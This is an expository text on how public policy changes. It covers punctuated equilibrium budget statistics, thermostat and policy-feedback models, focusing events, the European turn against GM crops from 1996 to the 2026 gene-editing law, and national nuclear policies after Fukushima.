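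Critics have questioned the assumption that the public is mistaken when it disagrees with experts. In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's work, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that rules about risk also endorse one view of how people should live over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. On their account, some of what looks like a cascade is disagreement about values. Case selection is another problem. Love Canal is famous because the campaign succeeded, and a theory built on successful campaigns cannot explain why most campaigns fail.

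### Punctuated equilibrium and the shape of change

Baumgartner and Jones developed punctuated equilibrium theory by studying individual issues such as nuclear power. In the 2000s they turned it into a general account of how governments handle information, based on two limits.

One explanation is limited attention. Specialist committees and agencies can deal with hundreds of issues at a time, but a president or a full legislature can deal with only a few. Most issues stay with specialists, who make small adjustments, but when one reaches the top, policy may change a great deal at once. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, call this disproportionate information processing, in which governments underreact to a problem for years and then overreact.

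The other limit is institutional friction, the effort it takes to get a decision through votes, vetoes and negotiations. Suppose a problem grows by 2 units a year, and lawmakers think a new law is worth the effort only once the rules have fallen 10 units behind. The rules stay the same for four years and then jump by 10 units in the fifth, even though the average change is 2 units a year.

Limited attention and friction should produce more tiny policy changes and more huge ones than a bell curve has, and fewer in between. If governments adjusted each programme in proportion to many independent pieces of news, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve, as sums of many independent influences usually do.

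Budgets are the usual test, because governments publish them every year in comparable categories. *Explaining Punctuations*, which updates a chart from an earlier book by Jones and Baumgartner, plots yearly changes in each category of American federal spending from 1947 to 2009. The chart has a high central peak and extremely wide tails, and mid-sized changes are missing. Researchers measure this pattern with L-kurtosis, a statistic that rises as more changes fall near the center and at the extremes. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and 0.236 for the double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails.

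Political scientists also compared 15 sets of American data on budgets, other parts of the policy process, election results and share prices. All 15 had the high peak and fat tails. The double-exponential curve was the best fit for every kind of data except budgets, whose tails were fatter still. Even without budgets, the data differed greatly from a bell curve.

| Size of change | Bell curve | Double exponential |
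|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter of a standard deviation | 20% | 30% |
| Between half and two standard deviations | 57% | 43% |
| More than three standard deviations | 1 in 370 | 1 in 70 |
| More than four standard deviations | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 |

The same comparison supports the idea of friction, because institutions where decisions took more effort had fatter tails. Researchers later found a similar ordering within several countries. Jones and colleagues reported in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) that budget changes in many Western democracies follow a power law, in which doubling the size of a change always divides its frequency by the same number. Two of them, Breunig and Jones, later warned with Fatke in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (2020) that the graphs scholars commonly used to identify power laws are misleading.

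The finding of fat tails seems secure. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* repeated the American analysis without various spending series that might distort it and found only small differences. But fat tails do not prove that attention or friction caused them, because some programmes are more volatile than others, and pooling them produces fat tails without any feedback. For example, if yearly changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent in nine programmes and 5 per cent in a tenth, the ten together have an ordinary kurtosis of about 16, compared with 3 for any bell curve. Most of the evidence also comes from Western democracies, which publish long runs of budgets.

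Even a perfect fit would not predict which budget category will change sharply, or when. In a budget with 60 categories, the double-exponential curve implies a change of more than four standard deviations about once every five years, compared with less than once every 250 years for a bell curve. An official who understood the theory in 1965 could have expected nuclear policy to change abruptly if it changed much at all, but could not have predicted that it would do so around 1971. Baumgartner and Jones accept this limit and offer the theory as an account of the whole system rather than a forecast for any one issue. Researchers who study early-warning signals have tried to make such forecasts.

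### Does policy satisfy demand or create it?

Budget distributions leave out the public's reaction to what the government has just done. Wlezien's thermostat model of 1995 puts that reaction in one line:

R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy that people prefer, P is the level they have, and R, their demand for more, is the difference between the two. If voters want 100 units of safety inspection and have 80, their demand is 20. If the government raises inspections to 95, demand falls to 5, even though voters still want 100. An accident that raises the preferred level to 110 then raises demand to 15. If the government overshoots to 120, demand becomes −10 and voters want cuts.

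Pollsters usually ask whether the government is doing too much or too little, which measures how much more or less people want than current policy provides (R), not the level of policy they want (P*). A fall in support for "more regulation" after a law passes may therefore mean only that people got what they asked for, though commentators often interpret it as a backlash.

Wlezien's American evidence came from public attitudes to spending on defence and social programmes. Soroka and Wlezien extended the work to Britain and Canada in *Degrees of Democracy* (2010). In all three countries, the public adjusted its demands to what governments spent, and governments followed public demand, mainly in areas that voters cared about. The public's response was weaker where federal and local governments shared responsibility, probably because voters found it harder to tell which government was doing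 what. Governments followed opinion between elections more closely in the United States than in the two parliamentary systems.

The thermostat model of public opinion assumes that voters notice when policy changes. Voters hear about defence budgets, but few could say whether chemical regulation became stricter last year. Spending is also easy to measure as more or less, whereas bans, licences and labelling rules have no common scale. The model probably suits technology policy best when a single visible law dominates the news.

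Paul Pierson's research suggests that policies can build support for themselves. In *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993), he argued that policies give people money, skills and reasons to organise, and shape how they see their interests. Those people then defend the policy. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), he compared Ronald Reagan's and Margaret Thatcher's attempts to cut pensions, the standard example. American Social Security had tens of millions of recipients and survived largely intact. Thatcher's government cut Britain's earnings-related pension much more easily. That scheme had started only in 1978, so few people were yet drawing much from it.

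The comparison is persuasive because both leaders wanted cuts and the programmes differed in age. But it covers only two countries, and Thatcher faced fewer institutional obstacles than Reagan did. Studies of this kind also tend to pick policies that survived, some of which were probably popular from the start.

The thermostat model and Pierson's argument can fit into one equation if the preferred level, P*, depends on existing policy. In that equation, each extra unit of policy changes P* by k units. As before, the preferred level starts at 100 and the actual level at 80. The actual level then rises to 95.

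| k | New preferred level | Demand for more (was 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 107.5 | 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 118 | 23 |
| −0.5 | 92.5 | −2.5 |

With k at 0, this is the plain thermostat. At 0.5, the policy wins supporters, as Pierson argued, but demand still falls, so a poll would show the thermostat pattern. Policy creates more demand than it satisfies only when k exceeds 1, and the loop then becomes reinforcing. The industry-growth loop works the same way, with light rules as the policy and companies as the beneficiaries.

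The last row, where k is negative, describes a policy that turns people against it. Jacobs and Weaver examined such policies in *When Policies Undo Themselves* (2015), partly because Pierson had explained stability so well that change seemed to need an outside shock. They described three ways a policy can undermine its own support. It may impose losses that organised groups did not foresee. Politicians may draw attention to its losses, knowing that voters mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Or new alternatives may make the existing policy look worse.

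The two-step licence for American reactors is an example of unforeseen losses, and the spread of CFC substitutes is an example of new alternatives.

A policy usually strengthens some groups and angers others at the same time, so in hindsight almost any outcome can look like the result of feedback that reinforced the policy or feedback that undermined it. To make a prediction, a researcher would have to say beforehand who will lose, how much, and whether they are organised, and few studies do this.

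### When disasters change policy

Most of these models include a shock but do little to explain which shocks matter. Thomas Birkland compared shocks in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of American earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defined a "potential" focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare and widely noticed, does harm or suggests worse to come, and affects a particular place or group. The word "potential" was meant to avoid a circular argument, because if only events that changed policy counted as focusing events, they would change policy by definition.

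Birkland studied congressional hearings and news coverage and found that the response to a disaster depended heavily on who was already organised. Organised scientists and engineers could bring proposals to hearings on earthquakes. Hurricanes did comparable damage but had few such advocates, and Congress mostly discussed relief payments. Environmental groups were ready when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Congress, which had been deadlocked over liability for oil spills since the 1970s, passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. After the accident at Three Mile Island, both supporters and opponents of nuclear power were organised. Opponents pointed to the melted core, supporters pointed to the containment building that had held, and the argument became more polarised.

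Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) examined what governments learned from disasters, including the attacks of September 2001. Officials often adopted ideas that specialists had promoted for years, whether or not those ideas addressed the cause of the disaster. Existing proposals may therefore be a better guide to the next law than the details of the next accident. But these studies covered only a few disasters, which differed in many ways besides which groups were organised. The *Exxon Valdez*, for example, spilled about 11 million gallons of oil along a spectacular coastline, and television showed the damage. That might have been enough to break the deadlock even if the environmental movement had been much weaker.

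## Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1996 to 2026

European rules on genetically modified (GM) crops tightened sharply within about three years, although nobody had shown that a GM food had made anyone ill. In 1996 the European Union (EU) allowed imports of GM soybeans without requiring a label. By the end of 1999 governments had stopped approving new GM crops, and most supermarket chains in northern Europe had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow hardly any GM crops. In 2026 the EU loosened its rules for some plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

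### Approval without labels

The first GM crops were designed to help farmers. Some survived a weedkiller that killed the weeds around them. Others carried a gene from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), that let them make their own insecticide. Shoppers gained very little. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, cites an estimate that if every farmer in the world switched to GM varieties, maize would become at most 4.9 per cent cheaper and soybeans 1.7 per cent cheaper.

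A 1990 EU law required separate approval for every GM crop because of how it was made. A company applied in one country, and other governments could object. If the governments failed to agree on a decision, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve the crop anyway. In January 1997 the Commission approved Bt 176, an insect-resistant maize, although France was the only member state in favour. Bt 176 also contained a gene for antibiotic resistance, which some national experts feared could spread to dangerous microbes.

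Many Europeans had already stopped believing official assurances about food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably passed to people, after years of telling them that beef was safe. *Making Europe unsafe for agbiotech* (Levidow 2009) cites a European Parliament report that accused the Commission of covering up the problem to protect the beef market. When American ships brought the first GM soybeans late that year, Greenpeace activists in rubber dinghies delayed them at several ports. The French newspaper *Libération* ran the headline "Alerte au soja fou" (mad soya alert).

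Shoppers did not object to every GM food. British supermarkets sold a conspicuously labelled GM tomato purée beside the ordinary kind, and it drew no public criticism, even after the protests over soya began. The GM purée was about 18 per cent cheaper, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*, and anyone who disliked it could buy the ordinary one. Shoppers could hardly avoid GM soya, however, because American traders mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones and manufacturers used soya in so many processed foods.

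### Objections, bans and an advertising campaign

Several governments had their own reasons to resist GM crops. Austria, which was promoting organic farming, banned GM crops that the EU had approved. Italy and Greece did the same. Denmark, which gets its drinking water from the ground, wanted regulators to consider how herbicide-tolerant crops would change the use of weedkillers. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us…?* (Mohorčich, 2018) describes how Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth supplied sympathetic regulators with scientific papers. The regulators then asked companies for more data, and by 1998 their requests had nearly halted the approval system.

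In 1998, France and Britain went from supporting genetically modified crops to restricting them. The French government had led the application for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape, but in November it refused to let farmers grow it. Britain postponed commercial planting of herbicide-tolerant crops for three years while researchers measured their effects on farmland wildlife.

Monsanto, the American company that had developed the GM soybeans, spent about £1 million on newspaper advertisements in Britain in the summer of 1998. The advertisements made the case for GM food and gave readers contact details for its critics. That autumn campaigners obtained a report by Monsanto's own pollster, Stanley Greenberg, which described "an ongoing collapse of public support". Britain's advertising regulator later upheld several complaints about the campaign.

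The advertisements may have strengthened the attention loop they were meant to calm. Mohorčich cites research by George Gaskell in which European attitudes to GM food worsened after press coverage increased, whether or not the coverage was hostile. Monsanto also offered only arguments, not a new label or test that might have started the reassurance loop. But GM food was in the news for other reasons that summer. Prince Charles attacked it in a newspaper, and the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Pusztai then lost his job, which critics presented as censorship, while other scientists disputed his experiment.

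In October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded". The apology gave critics a useful admission, but supermarkets had already made their decisions about genetically modified food.

### How the supermarkets moved

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| March 1998 | Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, promises GM-free own-brand food by 1 May |
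| 16–17 March 1999 | Marks & Spencer, then Sainsbury's |
| 29 March 1999 | Waitrose |
| Late April 1999 | Tesco, Unilever, Nestlé and Cadbury |
| Early May 1999 | Northern Foods, which supplied all the major British chains |
| June 1999 | EU environment ministers say they will block new approvals |

Iceland's founder, Malcolm Walker, later called the chain's decision "very much my personal decision" (GMWatch, *GM food was "foisted on consumers with no real understanding of the potential risks"*). Few other chains followed for a year. After British newspapers took up Pusztai's case in February 1999, nearly every large chain acted within three months.

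Own brands made supermarkets unusually sensitive to such a dispute. *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry* (Levidow and Bijman, 2002) explains that a chain which puts its name on a ready meal takes the blame for what is in it. Two decades of mergers had left a few large chains that competed fiercely over quality and could dictate terms to suppliers. They also had little to gain by keeping GM ingredients. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, then admitted that only a small percentage had, though even fewer wanted GM food.

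Each chain that dropped GM ingredients made it more expensive for the remaining chains to keep them and cheaper to drop them. Suppose, for example, that six equal chains use GM soya. A certified non-GM supply costs £12 million a year in total, which the chains using it share equally. Each chain that keeps GM soya loses £1 million of profit a year for every rival that has dropped it, because worried customers can shop there instead.

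| Rivals already GM-free | Yearly cost of dropping GM soya | Yearly cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £12 million | £0 |
| 1 | £6 million | £1 million |
| 2 | £4 million | £2 million |
| 3 | £3 million | £3 million |
| 4 | £2.4 million | £4 million |
| 5 | £2 million | £5 million |

In this case, every remaining chain saves money by dropping GM soya once three rivals have done so. Below that threshold, a chain will drop it only for some other reason, such as its founder's convictions.

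Real chains behaved in ways that fit both columns. FWi's *Sainsburys pledges GM-free food* (1999) reported that Sainsbury's had formed a consortium with Marks & Spencer and large retailers in France, Belgium, Switzerland and Italy to find non-GM crops. Members could share standards and suppliers, and most chains charged customers nothing extra. Tesco held out for another six weeks. The Independent reported that it gave in after customers and campaigners complained that it was the only big chain not to respond. About 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products, less than 1 per cent, contained modified soya or maize.

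British chains might simply have reacted to the same headlines at the same time. The Netherlands and Spain are a better test, because few people there opposed GM food. The figures below show the share of people opposed in surveys by Eurobarometer, the EU's polling programme.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| Austria | 69% | 70% |
| Luxembourg | 44% | 70% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
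| Belgium | 28% | 53% |
| Spain | 20% | 30% |
| Netherlands | 22% | 25% |

Dutch and Spanish chains dropped GM ingredients anyway. Levidow and Bijman found that French retailers owned all or part of three of Spain's largest chains and had applied their GM policy to those chains. In the Netherlands, the two largest retailers asked suppliers to label GM ingredients, and most suppliers changed their recipes instead. A quarter of shoppers is still a large group for a supermarket to upset, but the decision clearly spread across borders through shared owners and suppliers.

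Across the fifteen EU members, average opposition rose from 39 to 53 per cent, counting each country equally. The first survey took place in the autumn of 1996, more than six months after the mad cow announcement, so that scandal alone had not turned most Europeans against GM food. The scandal probably made them more likely to react to the next story. The second survey came after the supermarkets had withdrawn GM food, which may itself have persuaded some people that it was unsafe.

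### The halt and the rules of 2003

The EU had last approved GM crops in 1998. In June 1999, several environment ministers declared that they would block further approvals until the EU adopted stricter risk assessment, labelling and tracing. They wrote that they wanted "to restore public and market confidence". This wording is good evidence that the retailers' withdrawal influenced the law, although the ministers were also responding to voters.

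Regulation also helped to move the market. From 1998 EU rules required a label on food with detectable GM content, and by 1999 food companies were removing GM ingredients to avoid the label. The rule was meant to give shoppers a choice, but it helped to take GM food off the shelves. Retailers and manufacturers had also been competing over different definitions of "non-GM", so they wanted a common legal standard. Bernauer argues that campaigners had "driven a wedge" between the biotechnology companies and the food businesses they depended on. The industry-decline loop thus worked through a split within the industry.

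Two laws of 2003 extended labelling to ingredients made from GM crops, such as soya oil, even if no modified DNA remained in them. Every business in the supply chain had to pass on records of where GM material came from. Food needed no label if any GM material in it was there by accident and made up no more than 0.9 per cent. Meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed also needed no label. Farmers used far more soya and maize as feed than manufacturers used in food, and finding enough non-GM supplies would have been much harder for feed than for food. Imports of GM crops for feed therefore continued.

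The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, with a GM sweetcorn for import. The supermarkets did not bring GM ingredients back.

### Why the United States went the other way

American farmers planted the same crops in the same years. According to Mohorčich, almost 90 per cent of the country's soya was GM by 2006. American regulators approved most applications after fairly informal reviews and required no labels. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the difference.

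Bernauer emphasises that Europeans trusted their food regulators less than Americans trusted theirs. Americans had not had a comparable scandal, but a smaller one followed in 2000, when campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals, in taco shells, which the manufacturer had to recall. The episode produced only "some cracks" in the alliance supporting GM crops. Trust in regulators may have limited the damage, though opponents also had fewer ways to exploit the episode. David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) warns against treating trust as part of national character. Until about 1990 the United States was often the stricter regulator, as with its ban on CFC spray cans, so recent experience seems a better explanation than culture.

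Opponents also had more venues in Europe than in the United States. When one country tightened its rules, the others had to accept barriers within the EU's single market or tighten the common rules. Bernauer calls the result "ratcheting up". In the United States, three federal bodies kept control under a framework adopted in 1986, and states had little freedom to set stricter rules. McManigal (2013) credits this early framework with shaping the permissive outcome. Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer likewise argue in *When Cooperation Fails* (2009) that the two systems became entrenched and hard to reconcile. But European governments already had the right to object in January 1997, and the Commission approved Bt 176 regardless. The venues became decisive only once France and Britain stopped supporting approvals.

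The structure of the food industry explains more of the difference between Europe and the United States. American farmers, seed companies and food manufacturers mostly stayed united, and higher farm subsidies softened the loss of European sales. European farmers were divided. The largest French farmers' union wanted insect-resistant maize, while a rival union saw it as a threat to small farms. American retailers were also less concentrated than European ones and had less power over their suppliers. Rachel Schurman's *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (2004) and Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food* both treat differences in industry structure as central to the European movement's success.

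One American crop supports their argument. Monsanto sold GM potatoes in the United States, with regulators' approval, until large restaurant and catering companies told growers that they feared campaigns against their french fries. Growers then abandoned the potatoes. A few powerful buyers with a reputation to protect had the same effect there as supermarkets had in Europe, even though the regulators were permissive and the public mostly calm. (GM maize syrup and soya oil, which few people noticed in their food, remained common.)

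Trade interests explain the American response better than they explain the European rules. American exporters were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had good reason to press their government to act. Bernauer rejects protectionism, which American officials often blamed, as a cause of the European rules, because retailers and food manufacturers in Europe had acted before most farmers did, and livestock farmers needed imported soya.

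Two cases are too few to determine how much each factor contributed. Low trust made Europeans receptive to the campaign, concentrated retailers spread its effects, and the EU's many venues then turned a commercial decision into law. The retailers' role is the best supported of the three, because of the potato case.

### Twenty years of persistence

The change passes the three tests of a systemic shift. The EU went from approving GM crops without labels to tracing them through the whole supply chain. It did so although no one was known to have been harmed by GM food; the deaths from mad cow disease involved a different product. Most of the new rules also outlasted the protests. In a 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 66 per cent of respondents said they worried about GM organisms in food. In a 2019 survey that asked respondents to pick their main concerns from a list, only 27 per cent chose GM ingredients.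 The questions differed, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

The EU lost a World Trade Organization (WTO) case over GM crops, but the ruling changed little. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought the case in 2003. Bernauer expected the WTO to uphold the European rules, but in 2006 its panel ruled that the EU's halt on approvals had caused unjustified delays and that the national bans lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, or reject the EU's approval laws. Approvals had already resumed before the ruling, and because WTO rules bind governments, not companies, supermarkets could still refuse to sell GM food.

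The supermarket example shows why chains might stay GM-free even as concern fell. Once all six are GM-free, a chain that goes back to GM soya saves £2 million in supply costs but loses £5 million in profit from worried customers. It gains by going back only if that loss falls by more than 60 per cent. Chains did relax their policies where the use of GM crops was less visible to customers. In 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's and others stopped requiring non-GM feed for their poultry, but they kept GM ingredients out of own-brand food.

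The industry's departure also made Europe's rules harder to reverse. *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*, from ITIF, a think tank that favours biotechnology, says that academic laboratories abandoned the field and companies moved most of their operations to other countries. That left fewer people in Europe with a direct interest in changing the rules.

In 2015 the EU let each country ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use or the effect on local farming. Supporters hoped that countries that could ban the crops at home would stop obstructing their cultivation elsewhere. Seventeen countries and parts of two others opted out within months. The measure gave national resistance a legal basis but did not reduce it. Spain has grown most of the EU's only cultivated GM crop, an insect-resistant maize.

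### The gene-editing law of 2026

Gene editing reopened the debate over Europe's GM rules because it can change a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way still fell under those rules. Governments then asked the Commission to study the problem, and in 2023 it proposed separate rules for plants made with "new genomic techniques".

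According to the European Commission, Parliament and governments adopted the resulting law on 17 June 2026, and it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, the old GM rules still cover gene-edited plants. The Commission has yet to settle what a company must submit to show that its plant qualifies for the lighter rules.

The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) summarises the law's two categories. NGT-1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once regulators verify this, they will treat the plants like ordinary ones, and food made from them will need no GM label. NGT-2 plants have larger or more complex changes and will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

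*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, identifies several pressures behind the change. About 92 per cent of reported edits are small changes that standard tests generally cannot distinguish from natural mutations, which makes strict rules difficult to enforce on imports. Other countries had already loosened their rules. Approval under the GM rules could cost tens of millions of euros, more than most small breeders could afford. The existing policy was undermining itself in the way Jacobs and Weaver described.

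Food businesses were no longer split as they had been in 1999. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 organisations from across the food supply chain supported the law. The law's backers promised drought-tolerant maize and crops that need less pesticide, which gave it a more attractive policy image than herbicide-tolerant soya had. The lack of a label on the food probably also helped. In 1999 supermarkets had dropped GM ingredients to avoid a label, and campaigners will find it harder to single out a product that carries none.

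Critics say this takes away shoppers' right to choose. *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026) also argues that the law's criteria are not enough to show that an edited plant is equivalent to a conventional one. Small breeders worry about patents, which the law still allows.

The shift has not reversed for the crops of the 1990s. At Parliament's request, the law excludes from NGT-1 any plant engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide. That rule alone would exclude Monsanto's soybean and Bt 176 maize, which would also fail to qualify because they contain genes from other species.

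## Nuclear power after Fukushima, 2010 to 2026

News of the Fukushima accident reached every country in the same week, which makes national responses easier to compare than those to GM crops, where the dispute arrived at different times and through different scandals. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, so diesel generators took over. The plant was designed for waves of 5.7 metres, but about 45 minutes later a tsunami some 15 metres high flooded the generators. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

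By the end of June, Germany had decided to close all its reactors, while Britain was still planning new ones. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) found that safety requirements rose almost everywhere but that policies on nuclear power itself diverged. This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event hits many places at once and researchers compare the results. One flaw is that news coverage of the accident differed between countries. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) found that many newspaper articles in Germany and Belgium discussed what the accident meant for their own country, while fewer British articles did.

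### Germany leaves twice

Germans had been arguing about nuclear power for decades. AICGS's *The Conflict over German Nuclear Power and Renewables Rages On* (2022) traces the plan for an exit to a 1980 study by an institute in Freiburg, which the new Green Party took up. Grossman's *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power Policies in Europe* compares three countries and finds that a different shock mattered most in each. The 1973 oil crisis pushed France towards nuclear power, Three Mile Island pushed Sweden towards a phase-out, and the 1986 Chernobyl explosion did the same in Germany, where it turned public opinion almost completely around.

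In 2002 a German government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law that banned new reactors and would have closed the existing ones by about 2022. Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats promised to overturn it and won the 2009 election. In autumn 2010 her government extended the reactors' operating lives by an average of 12 years. Large protests followed, months before the tsunami.

Merkel suspended the extension on 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake, and the government ordered the seven oldest reactors off the grid. Ifri, a French think tank, estimated that those seven and an eighth reactor, which was already idle, had supplied about a tenth of Germany's electricity. On 27 March the CDU lost the state of Baden-Württemberg after 58 years in power there, and a Green became premier of a German state for the first time. On 30 May Merkel announced that every reactor would close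 by 2022.

The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the plan on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. Most of the Left party voted against it because the party wanted a faster exit, although OSW, a Polish research institute, writes that all parties voted in favour. OSW summarises the law as closing eight of the 17 reactors in 2011 and the rest in stages.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany reconsidered its timetable for closing its last three reactors. Eurointelligence reported that Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister, proposed closing one on schedule and keeping the other two available for a few more months, and that the CDU's Friedrich Merz attacked the plan with unusual fury. Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled Habeck and let all three run until 15 April 2023, when they shut for good.

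The 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power was a large response to an accident that had harmed nobody in Germany, where strong earthquakes are rare. It looks smaller as a change in policy, because Merkel's government was restoring the timetable from the 2002 law, which had been in force for eight years until a few months earlier. The bigger change was political, because the parties that had fought the timetable now voted for it.

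### Five other countries

| | Opinion before | Party competition | Opinion after | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mostly favourable | Both main parties supported nuclear power | Less favourable | Safety upgrades; a 2015 law to cut nuclear's share of electricity to 50%, later dropped |
| Britain | Divided | Both main parties wanted new reactors | Little change | New reactors went ahead |
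| Italy | Hostile since a 1987 referendum | Government wanted reactors, opposition did not | Less favourable | A referendum in June 2011 stopped the plans |
| Switzerland | Evenly split | Greens and Social Democrats opposed; national election due in October 2011 | Less favourable | No replacement of old reactors, which voters confirmed in 2017 |
| Japan | Accepting but uneasy | Both main parties supported nuclear power | Much less favourable | All reactors idle by May 2012, then slow restarts under a new regulator |

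Japan is the most instructive comparison because the harm was real and the public reaction was strong. A fatal accident in 1999 had already raised the share of Japanese who felt uneasy about nuclear power from 21 to 52 per cent, according to Big Think. After Fukushima, nuclear power's share of Japanese electricity fell from 29 per cent in 2010 to under 2 per cent in 2013. The government held a national public debate on energy in 2012. *Japan’s 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy* describes how opponents took part in the official process and organised mass protests outside it.

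When Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda let two reactors restart that summer, the crowds of protesters outside his residence grew to as many as 200,000. AsiaGlobal Online attributes the movement's strength partly to splits within the ruling party, which gave the protesters political allies. Yet *A New Wave Against the Rock* records that the conservative Liberal Democratic Party, which had long promoted nuclear power, won the election that December.

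Opponents of nuclear power had no large party to vote for. Dialogue Earth reported that the 2012 protests had inspired demonstrators to found a Green party, which they hoped to register in time for the election. The German Greens, by contrast, had first won seats in the Bundestag in 1983.

### What explains the variation

Public opinion explains little of the difference in policy. Latré and colleagues used a poll from March and April 2011, in which 23,331 people in 41 countries gave their current view of nuclear power and the view they recalled holding before the earthquake. Support fell from 51 to 46.5 per cent overall, and in every country except Spain. It fell by 14 percentage points in China and 12 in South Korea, but both countries went on building reactors.

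The team then tested which features of a country predicted a larger fall in support. Neither having nuclear plants nor relying heavily on them made a difference. Support fell more in countries near Japan, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers left out China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. It also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but only because of China and Russia. The researchers acknowledge that recalled opinions are a weak baseline. The poll had just reminded people of the accident, which probably exaggerated the change.

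Studies of politics explain policy changes after Fukushima better than studies of public opinion do, though they cover fewer countries. *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* (Bernardi, Morales and colleagues, 2018) followed news reports, polls, laws and editorials in 12 democracies for two years. It concluded that policy was more likely to change where protest was intense, public opinion matched it, and major political allies supported it. Japan had intense protest and matching public opinion, but only partial support from political allies. *Crisis and Essence of Choice* (Chien, 2014) compared six European countries and identified elections, past experience and institutions as the factors that mattered. With so few cases, both results are better read as hypotheses than as tested findings.

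Hoffman and Durlak (2016), in *The Shelf life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, read official reports from the United States, France and Germany. American and French officials treated the accident as an engineering problem caused by an extreme natural event and solvable with better equipment. An American task force made twelve safety recommendations, but Hoffman and Durlak found no sign that anyone considered using less nuclear power, even though American support for new plants fell from 57 per cent in 2008 to 43 per cent after the accident. In Germany, Chancellor Merkel asked engineers for advice but also appointed an ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power altogether.

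### Why Germany was ready to move

Germany had three things in place that most of these countries lacked.

Germany's 2002 phase-out law had already settled the hardest details, including a rough end date for nuclear power, and the electricity companies had planned around it for years. Ministers could therefore act within days of Fukushima without devising a new policy, as Birkland's work on disasters would suggest.

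Germany also had a strong Green party, so voters who turned against nuclear power could easily punish the government, and frequent state elections gave them regular chances to do so. In Britain, voters who felt the same way had to choose between two large parties that both wanted reactors.

Finally, Germany had an industry that could supply a substitute for nuclear power. A law of 2000 guaranteed wind and solar producers a fixed price for their electricity, which consumers paid for through their bills. Hoffman and Durlak report that renewables' share of supply rose from 10 per cent in 2005 to 20 per cent in 2011. The subsidy created companies that then had reason to lobby for more room on the grid, so the industry-growth loop worked in favour of a competitor of nuclear power. As with CFCs, a substitute made a ban look affordable. But renewables were only a partial substitute, and the government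 planned to fill the gap with more natural gas, much of it Russian.

These conditions made Germany responsive, but other countries acted without all of them. Switzerland had no phase-out law and still decided against new reactors. Italy had no working reactors to replace, and opponents of nuclear power there needed only to win a referendum. In the attention arithmetic, Germany had a high g in March 2011. The 2010 extension had already brought protesters onto the streets, so the accident intensified an existing dispute.

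### Conviction or electoral calculation

Many observers at the time thought Merkel was simply protecting the CDU's vote. *Germany's nuclear plants to shut down by 2022* (Wan, 2011) listed the chancellor's weak political position among the reasons for the decision. Days before the Baden-Württemberg election, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* published minutes of a meeting with industry leaders. According to the minutes, Merkel's economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, said that the coming elections put politicians under pressure and that their decisions were therefore not always rational. Brüderle said the minutes were wrong.

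In *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, Meyer and Schoen (2015) used online surveys in which Germans placed themselves and the parties on a scale from −5 (close every reactor now) to +5 (build more). Between mid-2010 and the week after the accident, the average CDU supporter moved from +1.5 to −1.3, a larger shift than among supporters of any other party. Only 92 CDU supporters answered the survey that week, but later, larger samples gave similar results.

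Meyer and Schoen then calculated how people would have voted if they had still seen the CDU as the pro-nuclear party of 2010. Between 9 and 14 per cent of its core supporters would have deserted it, a loss they estimated at one to two per cent of all votes. The true figure was probably higher, because rival parties would have had a reason to campaign on the issue if the CDU had kept its position. The change of policy won over few other voters. In May, 72 per cent of Germans did not find the change credible, although 60 per cent of CDU supporters did.

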